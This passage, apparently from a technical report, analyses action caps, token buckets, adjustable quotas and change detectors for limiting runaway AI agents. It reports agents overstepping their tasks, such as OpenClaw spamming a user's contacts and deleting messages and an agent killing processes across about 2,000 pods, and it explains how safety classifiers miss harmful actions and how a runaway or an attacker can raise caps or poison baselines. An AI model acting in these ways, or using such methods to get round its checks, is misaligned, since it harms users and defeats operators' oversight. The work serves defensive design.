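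The counter now stops an agent only when somebody is there to respond. Under Anthropic's March rules, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. Under the later rules, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent keeps working. False alarms therefore no longer end long jobs, but an unattended agent gets unlimited attempts. If an agent kept trying variations on a bad action and the classifier missed 17% of them, one would get through after about six attempts on average.

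### Actions that do harm only in bulk

The 500 messages that OpenClaw sent from Chris Boyd's account are a difficult case for this view. Sending messages was part of the agent's job, and a check of each message separately might have allowed all of them. The record agent's loop raises the same problem, because every write in it looks like a routine correction.

Auto mode does catch some bulk harm. Its rules block mass deletion from cloud storage, and commands to a shared computing cluster that would affect other people's jobs as well as the one the user named. At Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software. The scale of commands like these is clear from their wording. The classifier has much less evidence of scale when an agent does the same damage through 2,000 separate commands. It does receive the session's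 earlier actions, so it could detect the repetition, but it would then need a standard for how many actions are too many, which would be an action cap.

The classifier also misses more dangerous actions as volume grows. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day then does harm about once every six days, and one that takes 10,000 does harm nearly twice a day. Checking each action reduces the expected harm by a fixed proportion but, unlike a token bucket, sets no maximum. So even operators who trust their classifier have a reason to keep a ceiling on volume.

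### When a generous limit is still too low

It is hard to guess how high a ceiling must be to be safe. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 openly available models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel, matching invoices and repairing software. They limited each run to 64 tool calls and set two limits on how much text a model could produce. They had planned to base the limits on trial runs, but instead chose the widest setting they had listed. Trial runs then showed that even this setting cut off successful work by models that reason at length before acting, so on November 21, 2026, before the experiment began, they raised both text limits by another step. They describe the resulting limits as "fixed ceilings, not values calibrated to be just sufficient".

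The scripted solutions had completed every task in 10 to 18 tool calls, within the smallest limits on the list. Someone who measured only what the tasks required would therefore have set the limits far too low for some of the models. Measured caps have a similar problem, because the old baseline may no longer fit when a company replaces its agent's model. Even after the increase, the limit on total text per run ended 23 of the 1,080 runs, or about 2%.

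High ceilings posed very little risk for Zhu and colleagues, though, because the people and companies in the tasks were fictional and a runaway agent could waste only computing time. Their software also ended a run when the agent kept repeating the same action or error, which catches simple loops without any limit on volume. The episode shows how easily a text limit can stop good work, but a high limit is riskier for an operator whose agent can write to real customer records.

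### When a ceiling is too high to matter

In 2016 Merrill Lynch, an American investment bank, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle charges that its limits on trading orders were too high to work. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), an announcement by the SEC, the US securities regulator, says the bank caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. The limits capped the number of shares in a single order, much as an operator might cap how many records one command can change.

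Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that typically traded about 79,000 shares a day, so an order 63 times the normal daily volume could pass. Other trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which the bank reduced to 50,000 after the investigation began. Since it could cut them by a factor of 500, its legitimate trading had probably never needed limits that high.

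Much smaller orders did serious damage. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the regulator's order, reports that the bank used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, whose price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, which reproduces a statement by the exchanges, describes an order for 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum, about 12% of the stock's average daily volume. The trader added a second order for 150,000 shares in the last minute of trading, and the price dropped from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled the trades at or below $87.56.

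A lower limit would have stopped these orders, but it might have stopped good ones too. In another case, a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over the course of a day, but a trader sent the whole order to the market at once. Because only the timing was wrong, a limit on how much could reach the market within a few seconds would have separated the mistake from the legitimate order better than any limit on the order's size.

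The Merrill Lynch case is also an imperfect test of high ceilings, because people who favor them want strong checks on each action as well, and the firm's checks were inadequate. The exchanges found that some trading desks had been late to add a check for orders priced far from the market, and they objected that the firm's limits were too high to work without other controls.

Merrill Lynch's experience does show how a useless ceiling can stay in place for years. The bank periodically reviewed its controls and confirmed that they were working as expected, but those reviews did not cover whether limits that high could stop a bad order. Over about three years it had filed more than 200 petitions with the exchanges over clearly erroneous trades, and it could have checked how many of those trades a lower limit would have prevented.

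An operator can test an AI agent's ceiling in the same way, by replaying past accidents, and can also compare the ceiling with how much the agent could damage. A cap of 5,000 deletions does not protect an inbox of 2,000 messages. For the record agent, the company could start from the number of wrong records its staff could repair in a day. If that number is below 400, no fixed daily cap can both allow the price change and limit a runaway agent's damage to what the staff could repair.

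## The case for caps that adjust to the work

Suppose the company's staff can repair 60 wrong records in a day. The company could set the agent's daily cap at 60 writes on ordinary days and 400 on the day prices change. If prices change once a month, a fast loop on a randomly chosen day would make about 71 bad writes on average, compared with 400 under a permanent cap of 400. The true average would probably be somewhat higher than 71, because the agent has more chances to go wrong during a large job.

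An agent's work can also change faster than people revise its cap. The company may have given the record agent a new model, another tool and 120 more customers since someone last measured it. An operator with a hundred agents and five capped actions for each has 500 caps to keep up to date. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* makes a similar argument about cloud service limits. Growing use can run into a limit and make a system unstable, so AWS suggests that customers consider automating their requests for increases. It lists tracking limits in spreadsheets as a common mistake.

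Operators annoyed when a cap stops legitimate work are also likely to raise it, as the Codex users' broad exceptions suggest, so the cap may as well adjust based on evidence.

Adjustable caps differ in the evidence required to raise them. Some rise with the agent's recent use. Others rise when software requests an increase and the request satisfies a rule. The strictest rise only after a person or another system has checked that the agent's earlier work was good. The difference matters because a runaway agent can raise a cap that follows use just by continuing to run.

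### Caps that follow use, and caps that rise on request

Google Cloud's *Quota adjuster* is meant to prevent outages by raising a customer's quotas as use grows. It covers quotas on many cloud services, including the number of requests a customer may send to a generative model each minute. If peak use has approached the quota over a certain period, the software tries to raise the quota, typically by 10% to 20%. It works only for customers with enough past use to support a prediction.

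Steps of this size suit steady growth. A cap of 60 needs 11 increases of 20% to reach 400, or 20 increases of 10%, which would be too slow for a price change. The adjuster also never tries to lower a quota. This may matter little to a cloud provider, but it would undermine a safety cap, because one busy period could leave the cap permanently high.

AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes a mode called Notify and Auto-Adjust, which automatically requests a higher quota when use passes 80% of the current one, and again at 95%. Software approves or rejects these requests without AWS's support staff, and its criteria may be stricter than theirs. A customer whose automated request fails can ask the staff instead. AWS (2025) promotes the feature as a way to grow without unexpected interruptions. Customers can also write their own version for Google's services. Google Cloud's *Cloud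 Quotas API overview* describes a program that requests more at 80% of the quota, subject to Google's approval.

High use triggers these requests, so a cap raised this way still comes close to following use. A rule protects more when it depends on something other than use. For example, the company could let the record agent's software request one write for each customer whose price has changed, valid for that day only. A loop on an ordinary day would get no increase, because no prices had changed.

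The request also has to come before the job starts, because a notice that use has reached a threshold could arrive after the job is done. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* says such notices typically arrive within an hour. At 300 writes a minute, the record agent would finish 400 records in 80 seconds.

### Earning a higher limit

Customers of SES, Amazon's bulk email service, must earn larger quotas. The default is 200 emails in any 24 hours and one email a second. According to AWS's *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas*, the service may raise these limits automatically for a customer who regularly sends close to the quota without exceeding it. The customer must also send to real outside recipients who want the mail, and keep bounces and complaints low.

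According to AWS's *Reputation metrics messages*, AWS reviews an account when 5% of its emails go to addresses that don't exist (hard bounces) or recipients mark 0.1% as spam (complaints). It may stop the account from sending at 10% hard bounces or 0.5% complaints.

The sender can't easily fake this evidence, because it comes from recipients and their email providers. An agent that spammed its user's contacts, as OpenClaw did, would draw complaints, so its quota wouldn't grow. However, complaints arrive only after people have received the messages, so the quota has to limit the first mistake. Complaints can then limit how far the agent repeats it.

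Even this system handles bursts badly. AWS's *Managing Your Amazon SES Quota* explains that automatic increases suit slow growth. An AWS customer that normally sends only routine messages about transactions has to apply in advance and explain why if it suddenly needs to notify all its own customers at once. AWS wants more detail for larger jumps. The record agent's price change is the same kind of job. An agent with bursty work may also not qualify for automatic increases, since on most days it uses far less than its quota.

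Past good work is also weaker evidence about an agent than about an established business. If the company replaces the agent's model, or an attacker takes control of the agent, the agent keeps a cap it earned while behaving differently. An operator who uses earned caps should probably reset them to the starting level whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

### Budgets that grow during a task

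A cap can also adjust within a single task. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a compromised tool pads its results with useless text. At each step, the agent's model typically rereads all earlier tool results, and the user pays for them again. If the opening prompt has *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, then *N* model calls read *NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T*/2 tokens. Going from 5 calls to 12 increases the tool-result portion from 10*T* to 66*T*, so long tasks become expensive even without an attack.

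Zhang and colleagues first tried a fixed limit of five consecutive steps that use tools. They tested it on 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, such as reconciling data or debugging a program, and it interrupted every one at the sixth step. They then enforced the limit only when the agent's stored context was growing abnormally. This version interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and their full set of defenses still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

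That result is weaker than it looks, partly because Zhang and colleagues had used the same 60 workflows to design the new limit. The test also could not show whether relaxing the depth limit let attacks through, because other checks, mainly a detector of sudden growth in context, stopped all 41 attacks before they reached it. In a separate set of seven constructed attacks, the fixed depth limit was the first check to stop four, all of which kept growth low. A limit that relaxes when growth is low would give such attacks more steps, until they reached the limit on cost.

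The fixed cost limit of $0.10 per task still stopped seven of the 60 workflows, so Zhang and colleagues tested a budget that grows with progress. They gave an agent 24 new tasks with ten milestones each and ran every task under both the fixed budget and a growing one. The growing budget started at $0.10, rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and reached $0.16 after all ten, which left room for the final answer.

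| | Fixed at $0.10 | Released on milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 24 | 13 | 22 |
| Tasks stopped by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Tasks lost to tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost of a run | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The fixed budget stopped nine tasks, each of which had passed nine of its ten milestones. The user had paid for nearly all of each job and got no finished result, probably because the budget was a cent or two short.

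As Zhang and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't show that the milestones caused this gain, because the growing budget was also larger. A fixed budget of $0.16 would have allowed every run that the milestone budget allowed. Releasing money gradually can't help an agent finish more work than giving it the full amount at the start, but it can stop a failing run sooner, at $0.10 instead of $0.16 if the agent never reaches the seventh milestone. Testing that benefit would require runaway runs, but all 24 tasks were legitimate.

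The order of the runs also mattered, since eight of the nine interruptions came when the fixed-budget run went first. When it went second, the provider had already cached more of the text, and it charges less for cached text. Pricing can therefore affect whether a dollar cap trips, but not whether a cap on the number of actions does.

### Releasing the price change in batches

Milestones could be more useful for the record agent, where the gap between an ordinary day and a burst is much wider than the gap between $0.10 and $0.16. The company could allow the agent 60 writes, have a separate program compare the changed records with the new price list, and allow another 60 if they match. The job would take seven batches. If the agent went wrong and the program checked every record, the company could stop it after at most 60 bad writes.

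The company could save effort by checking only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the writes in a large batch are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *s* records includes none of them is about (1 − *p*)^*s*. If a fifth of the writes are wrong and the sample has ten records, the chance is about 11%. A loop that gets every record wrong would fail the first check.

The check also has to measure progress. An agent that repeatedly writes the correct price to the same 60 records would pass a check of prices alone. Zhang and colleagues count only milestones that the software running the agent has verified and that move the task forward, and ignore any report of success from the model or its tools. For the price change, this means counting each customer once, so repeated writes don't count as progress.

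### When the runaway raises its own cap

If heavy use counts as evidence that an agent needs a higher cap, a runaway agent will produce that evidence. An attacker who takes over an ordinary cloud account can do the same.

Google sorts Gemini customers into tiers, with a higher monthly spending limit at each tier. In March 2026 it made upgrades automatic and immediate for customers who meet the criteria, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes how this kind of rule helped an attacker. The attacker found a service that a developer named Davies had put online months earlier and used it to send requests at Davies's expense. The account had a $2,000 limit, but when spending passed $1,000, Google moved it to the next tier, with a limit of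 between $20,000 and $100,000. Keeping the $2,000 limit and enforcing it promptly would have prevented most of the bill.

Recalculating a threshold from recent data can cause the same failure without an attacker. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a system that splits an overloaded agent into two specialized ones. The system combines six measures, such as the agent's queue length and error rate, into an overload score, and splits the agent when the score exceeds a threshold three times in a row. In an early version, the threshold was the 95th percentile of all scores so far, including the latest. During a sustained overload, the threshold rose with the score, so the system never split the agent.

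For example, suppose an agent has 37 normal scores and then jumps to a high, constant level. The first high score exceeds the 95th percentile. After the second, more than 5% of the scores are high, so the 95th percentile is itself a high score. Nothing exceeds it after that, so the system never records three scores in a row above the 95th percentile.

Sidik and colleagues fixed the problem by calculating the threshold from the first 20 readings and then freezing it. In one logged trial, the overload began at reading 38 and the system, using the frozen threshold, acted at reading 41. The trial tested an overload detector, not an action cap, but a cap set at a rolling percentile has the same problem.

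Using a longer history only delays the failure. Suppose the company caps the record agent at the 95th percentile of its attempted writes per minute over the past week. Five percent of a week is 8 hours and 24 minutes. If a loop starts at six in the evening and a throttle slows it without stopping it, the loop will fill that five percent by about 2:24 in the morning, and the cap will jump to 300 writes a minute. A latch would prevent this by stopping the agent, so the loop would add no more bad data to the history.

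The loop can still drive up its own cap even if the software counts only the writes that the cap allows. It can't exceed the cap, but it can stay at the cap all night, and software like Google's adjuster treats sustained use near a limit as a reason to raise it. Thirteen increases of 20% would multiply the cap by more than ten.

### Poisoning a baseline slowly

An attacker who knows how the baseline works can try to shift it gradually. Security researchers have studied this problem for years in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyzed a simple detector that averages past observations and flags any new one beyond a set distance from the average. The attacker repeatedly adds observations just inside that distance, and each one passes as normal while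 moving the average slightly toward the activity the attacker wants to hide.

The number of additions an attacker needs depends on the detector's memory. If the detector keeps a fixed number of observations, *n*, and each new one replaces an average one, every addition moves the average by *r*/*n*, so moving it a distance of *Dr* takes *Dn* additions. If the detector keeps every observation, each addition moves the average less than the one before, and the attacker needs about *n*(*e*^*D* − 1). With *n* = 1,000 and *D* = 3, that is 3,000 additions for the fixed memory and about 19,000 for the unlimited one. But a detector that keeps every observation is also slow to adjust to legitimate changes, which are the reason to have an adjustable cap.

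Kloft and Laskov also found that the attacker's gain has a strict limit if the attacker controls a small enough share of the data. A baseline drawn from a single agent lacks that protection, because a compromised agent may produce all of the data. Pooling data from many similar agents would provide it if the attacker controlled only a few of them, but agents with different jobs would then share a baseline that fits none of them well.

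An attacker can corrupt the baseline even if suspicious periods are left out of it. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) examines detectors that retrain only on data that raised no alert. The attacker gets around this with a series of changes small enough to pass. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) notes that operators retrain such detectors so that they can adjust to gradual change, and a patient attacker can make its changes gradual. Both papers assume an attacker with inside knowledge, such as when the retraining takes place. An ordinary loop isn't designed to evade detection, so slow poisoning matters mainly for agents that somebody has a reason to attack.

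### Keeping an adjustable cap under control

A frozen baseline solves the problem only until the work changes. The operator then has to choose a new period, confirm that the agent behaved well during it, and freeze the new baseline. This amounts to a measured cap with scheduled revisions, so the two approaches handle gradual growth in much the same way.

A fixed outer ceiling limits the damage if the adjustment goes wrong. Automatic increases in SES stop at one million emails a day, and customers who need more must apply. Google's quota adjuster doesn't request increases to a quota that the customer has capped manually. The tiers in Davies's case had no such ceiling, because the limit rose with spending. An operator shouldn't base the ceiling on use, because it would then have the same weakness as the adjustable cap inside it.

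The ceiling must also act quickly. Google now offers spend caps that pause new use of certain services, including its Gemini models and its agent platform, once a monthly budget runs out. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that customers still pay for any use before the pause takes effect. PPC Land put that delay at about ten minutes for the caps Google introduced in March. An agent writing 300 records a minute would write 3,000 in that time, so a limit on the bill can't replace a counter that checks each action before it runs.

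Limiting how often a cap may rise gives people time to notice a problem. If the record agent's cap can rise by 20% once a week, it takes 11 weeks to get from 60 to 400, and the operator can look into each increase. If it can rise every hour, the same climb takes 11 hours and could happen overnight. The weekly limit makes the cap too slow for bursts, but any cap that follows use would be too slow for them anyway. The operator can let the cap follow use slowly as the business grows and handle each burst with a separate, temporary allowance.

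That allowance is only as reliable as the information used to set it. If the rule grants more writes when more tasks are waiting, an agent that can create tasks can raise its own cap. The price list is a better basis, provided the agent can read it but not edit it, and it can also be used to check each batch. Many jobs have no comparable list. When OpenClaw sorts an inbox, for example, no other system lists the messages that should be deleted, so only the user can judge whether the first ten deletions were right.

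## Whether a count of actions can tell a burst from a runaway

An action cap limits how many actions an agent can take in a given period, whether or not those actions are right. A cap would be enough to tell a burst from a runaway if legitimate bursts were all about the same size, because a much larger one would almost certainly be a runaway. But in 2026 several groups of researchers measured how much agents do in everyday use, and the amount varies enormously.

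### How much agents do at a time

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their daily work. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11.7 million model calls from a large platform for general-purpose agents, which write code, analyze data and do office work. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examines four Microsoft 365 products, including a research agent. Some of these figures count tool calls and others count model calls, but the two are close, since the coding agents made about 1.2 tool calls per model call.

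| Measure | Source | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per user instruction | Zhu and colleagues | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Tool calls per session | Zhu and colleagues | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Model calls per task that a user started | Zheng and colleagues | 2 | 12 | 39 |
| Model calls per task that started automatically | Zheng and colleagues | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Model calls per session, research agent | Arya and colleagues | 13 | – | 160 |

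If the developers had capped each instruction at 113 tool calls, the cap would have tripped about 390 times in eight months, or roughly once a month for each developer. That may be tolerable. On the general-purpose platform, though, the busiest 5% of sessions accounted for 56% of all model calls, so a cap that tripped only in those sessions could still interrupt the ones where most of the work happens.

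Tasks that started automatically had a much lower 99th percentile than those that users started. An operator can therefore give automatic tasks a lower cap, which is useful because people are less likely to be watching them.

Agents also work in short spells with long idle periods in between. In Microsoft's research agent, the median pause between model calls was 7.5 seconds while the agent worked on an instruction and 125 seconds when it was waiting for a new one. The waits for new instructions made up 7% of the pauses but nearly 93% of the idle time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports sessions in commercial use that sat idle for minutes to hours between steps. An agent's average rate over a day is therefore a poor guide to its rate while it is working.

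A cap on speed can also miss a runaway agent that works at a normal pace. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, an agent making a series of tool calls typically started a new model call every 8.3 seconds, with 1.2 tool calls each, or just under nine actions a minute. An agent stuck in a loop that calls the model on every pass would run at about the same pace as one doing useful work, so it would never empty a bucket that refills at ten a minute. To reach 300 writes a minute, an agent would probably have to run a script or send many actions at once.

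### A tail that moves

The longest runs can change in length while typical ones stay the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code turn, the time the agent works before it stops, stayed near 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

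Suppose an operator with similar usage had decided in October to stop any turn that reached 25 minutes, expecting to interrupt one in a thousand. By January the cap would have stopped turns more often, and an operator who tracked only the typical turn would not have seen why. To keep the rate at one in a thousand, the operator would have had to nearly double the cap, which would have let an unnoticed runaway continue for another 20 minutes.

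Few operators could track such a change in their own records. An agent that takes 20 turns a day needs 50 days to produce the 999 turns required to set a limit that only one normal turn in a thousand would exceed, and Anthropic's figure nearly doubled in about 100 days.

Anthropic's newer paper, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts actions instead of minutes, so it doesn't show whether the tail has kept moving. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100, which agrees well with the coding sessions in the table. In typical sessions, an instruction from a novice at the task led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12. A cap that suits an agent while a novice uses it may therefore start to trip when an expert takes over, even though the agent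 hasn't changed.

### The token bucket as a change detector

Factories had to decide when a change in a series of numbers was a sign of trouble long before there were AI agents. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, for noticing when a production process has gone wrong. An inspector takes a measurement *x* in each period, subtracts an allowance *r*, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

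*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *r*).

The inspector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *b*. *S* is calculated in the same way as the number of tokens missing from a bucket. A token bucket with a latch is therefore a CUSUM test of the agent's rate of action, with the refill rate as the allowance and the burst allowance as the threshold.

The theory of CUSUM shows when a token bucket is a good detector. Suppose that legitimate actions arrive independently of each other at an average of λ₀ a minute, and that a runaway raises the average to λ₁. The evidence from a minute with *x* actions is the logarithm of how much likelier that count is at the higher rate, which works out as *x* ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). Dividing by ln(λ₁/λ₀) turns this into *x* − *r*, with

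*r* = (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀).

A bucket with this refill rate adds up all the evidence in the counts. For a rise from 5 actions a minute to 20, *r* is about 10.8. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, under these conditions, no other test with as few false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

Bursty work violates the assumption of independence. Once the record agent has written one new price, another write is very likely to follow, so 50 writes in a minute are much weaker evidence of a runaway than the formula implies.

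The detection delay is the time a full bucket takes to empty. At λ actions a minute, this is *b*/(λ − *r*) minutes, because *S* rises by λ − *r* each minute. A runaway slower than *r* never trips the cap on its own, but it can if legitimate work is running at the same time, because λ is the agent's total rate. With *r* = 10 and *b* = 60, a loop that makes nine writes a minute alongside four legitimate ones raises *S* by three a minute and trips the cap after 20 minutes and 180 bad writes. At night, with no other work, the same loop would run until morning without tripping the cap.

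A lower refill rate helps here. The actions in the record agent's log also fit within a bucket with *r* = 5 and *b* = 75, which would stop that loop in about 19 minutes even if the loop ran alone.

### Why a larger burst allowance may not help much

Operators can reduce false trips by raising the cap *b*, but how well this works depends on how quickly large bursts become rare. If burst sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, which has a thin tail, the chance that a burst exceeds *b* is *e*^(−*b*/*m*), so each fixed addition to the cap divides the number of false trips by the same factor. With a heavy tail, the chance falls only as a power of *b*, such as *b*^(−α), and the operator has to multiply the cap by a fixed factor to get the same reduction each time.

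Network engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. In *On the Self-Similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic* (1994), Leland, Taqqu, Willinger and Wilson found that traffic on a laboratory's network looked bursty whether they plotted it in intervals of hundredths of a second or of more than a minute. The bursts did not average out over longer intervals, although standard models predicted they would. Crovella and Bestavros, in *Self-Similarity in World Wide Web Traffic* (1997), traced similar behavior on the web largely to the heavy-tailed distribution of file sizes.

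Agents' work seems to have a heavy tail too. In an exponential distribution, the 99th percentile is twice the 90th. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the 99th percentile was 3.8 times the 90th for a single instruction and 8.2 times for a whole session.

The table below shows how this affects a cap on actions per instruction. Both tails start from the measured 90th percentile of 30. The heavy tail keeps growing by the measured ratio of 3.8, so its last two caps are extrapolations. The final column assumes one task in 1,000 is a runaway that goes on until something stops it.

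| Legitimate tasks that exceed the cap | Cap, thin tail | Cap, heavy tail | Chance that a task at the cap is a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 30 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 113 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | about 430 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 | about 1,600 | 91% |

An operator can eventually distinguish a burst from a runaway by counting actions, but it takes much longer when task sizes have a heavy tail. To be 91% sure, the operator would have to wait for about 1,600 actions, compared with 120 under a thin tail. Under the thin tail, a legitimate task that has reached 113 actions has less than one chance in 5,000 of reaching 226. Under the heavy tail, the chance is 30%, because a task that is already large often turns out to be much larger.

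The last column depends on how common runaways are. If only one task in 10,000 runs away, each percentage moves down a row, and even a task that reaches 1,600 actions is no more likely to be a runaway than a burst.

Counting actions over a small unit of work helps tell a burst from a runaway. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes runs on five sets of test tasks, in which one agent took 786 turns on a single data-analysis task, with at least one tool call in each turn. A cap of 1,438 tool calls per session, the 99th percentile for the developers, might have let it finish. A cap of 113 per instruction would have stopped it within about the first seventh of the run. The comparison is rough because test tasks differ from developers' daily work, but an operator who caps only the session lets one task that goes wrong use the allowance for a whole day's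 work.

### Errors

The 786-turn run was probably a loop of failed edits. The agent used Google's Gemma 4 model with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In that setup, it tried to edit files 2,757 times across the data-analysis tasks, and 95.4% of the attempts failed. It averaged 109 turns per task, compared with 18 with reasoning turned on. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agent kept retrying edits without recovering from the errors.

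A cap on errors could have stopped this much sooner than a cap on actions. CUSUM can use any kind of evidence if each observation adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is in a runaway than in normal work. Suppose that 10% of edits fail in normal work and 95.4% fail in a runaway. A failed edit then adds ln(0.954/0.1), or about 2.3, to *S*, and a successful one subtracts about 3.0. With the threshold at 13.8, normal work would cause a false alarm no more than once in a million edits on average, but seven failures in a row would raise the alarm.

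That calculation treats failures as independent, but in practice they cluster. If another program has locked a file, every edit to it fails until the lock is gone, so false alarms would be more frequent than calculated. Even so, seven is far fewer than the hundreds of actions that a count of volume needs.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that checks agents' code for potential loops before the code runs. It finds the paths by which an agent can return to an earlier step and checks whether an effective limit covers each one. Among 6,549 Python projects, they confirmed 68 unlimited loops in 47 projects. In 17 cases the software could retry a failed step forever, in 16 it could keep running tools for as long as the model produced tool calls, and in 14 a conversation between agents had no limit on turns.

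Fewer than 1% of the projects had such a loop, but the share of agents that run away could be lower or higher. A project may never enter its loop, and the search left out agents that keep going without making progress in ways that can't be seen from the code alone.

One of the loops is in a virtual assistant that the chip company NVIDIA publishes as a template. Whenever the model returns an empty answer, the software prompts it for "a real output" and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Useful work should rarely need more than a few such retries, even when the job takes hundreds of actions. An operator can therefore set a very low cap on retries without interrupting bursts, as long as the cap applies to the whole loop and not just to each call from one agent to another.

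Errors are no help when a runaway's actions succeed. OpenClaw had no trouble deleting its user's messages, and that was the problem.

### Repetition

An agent stuck in a loop often repeats the same action even when that action succeeds. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested repetition as a warning sign in text games where a small, fast model called Jev chose each action. They looked for games in which Jev took the same action in the same situation at least three times. The situation had to match because repeating an action can make sense once something has changed. In 100 games of navigation and retrieval, Jev won all 36 games without such repetition and only 3 of the 64 with it.

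Yu and colleagues then had a larger language model take over for up to two actions whenever Jev was about to repeat itself in this way. With one such model, GLM-5.3, the pair won 99% of the navigation games. They won 74% when the larger model took over at random moments, about as often overall. The random takeovers lasted only one action, which may explain part of the gap, but repetition seems to be a good sign that an agent is stuck.

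Blocking the repeated action raised Jev's wins from 39 to 62, while every larger model the team tried raised them to at least 97. An operator who forbids repetition may end a loop without getting the agent back to useful work.

For the record agent, repetition would be a much better signal than volume. The price change writes each customer's new price once, so none of its 400 writes repeats another. A rule that stops the third identical write would stop a loop on a single record after two writes. A loop that cycles through *k* records would make 2*k* writes before the rule stopped it, or 120 writes for 60 records.

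The operator has to decide what counts as the same action. OpenClaw's messages to Chris Boyd and his wife may all have been worded differently, but a limit on messages to the same person would have caught them. If the definition is too broad, it will catch legitimate work, such as an agent checking every minute whether a program has finished. Hou and colleagues built a filter for harmless loops like this, and when they turned it off, false alarms rose from 6 to 41.

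Repetition also appears too late as a warning sign to prevent a single irreversible mistake. Yu and colleagues included cooking games in which an agent can permanently ruin an ingredient. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action, but only 83 when it took over from Jev after signs of repetition. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. Checking each risky action is better protection against such mistakes.

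### Progress and growth

An operator who can measure progress can base the limit on it. The milestone budgets described earlier release money as a task advances, and a token bucket can work in a similar way. Suppose a write uses a token only if it doesn't give one more customer the correct new price. The price change then uses no tokens, however fast it goes, while a loop uses one for every write and empties a bucket of 60 after about 60 writes. The company gets the low cap it wants without stopping the price change by mistake, but only because the price list defines progress so clearly.

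Measuring growth in the agent's context requires no such definition. Zhang and colleagues' rule for detecting sudden growth fires if one step adds more than 10,000 tokens, or if it adds more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the length of the first prompt. The rule fired on 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, both of which had started from unusually short prompts. Setting a minimum value for the prompt length used in that comparison removed both false alarms.

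They compared this adjusted rule with a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens on recordings of six kinds of attack.

| | Adjusted growth rule | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 1,050 harmless runs | 0 | 0 |
| Average turn at which it acted | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Share of the attack's cost already spent | 5.1% | 26.1% |

The growth rule acted in half as many turns and let through about a fifth of the cost. For this kind of attack, how fast a quantity changes is more informative than how large it is. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the rule after seeing it cause two false alarms, so the adjusted rule's lack of false alarms is less impressive than it looks. The 1,050 runs were also five passes through the same set of 210, so they are less varied than the number suggests.

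The same thresholds may not suit every agent. In the coding sessions, a step that enlarged the context added about 1,800 tokens on average, well below 10,000. But Arya and colleagues found that 91% of the Microsoft research agent's sessions with more than one model call included a call with less context than the one before, typically about a quarter as much. If an agent dropped from 68,000 tokens to 16,000 for one call and then returned to the full context, the growth rule would stop it for doing normal work.

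A runaway can also show none of these signals. An agent that sends one unwanted message to each of 500 contacts repeats nothing, gets no errors and adds little to its context at each step. If the operator measures progress by contacts reached, the agent also makes steady progress. Telling 500 customers about a new price would produce the same pattern of actions, and the only difference is whether anyone wanted the messages sent. Unless a check on each message catches the mistake, only a cap on volume will stop the agent before it reaches the last contact.

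## What false trips and missed runaways cost, and the cap that balances them

When a limit on volume is the only thing that can stop an unwanted mass mailing, the operator has to pick a number and accept some false trips and some missed runaways. The right number depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

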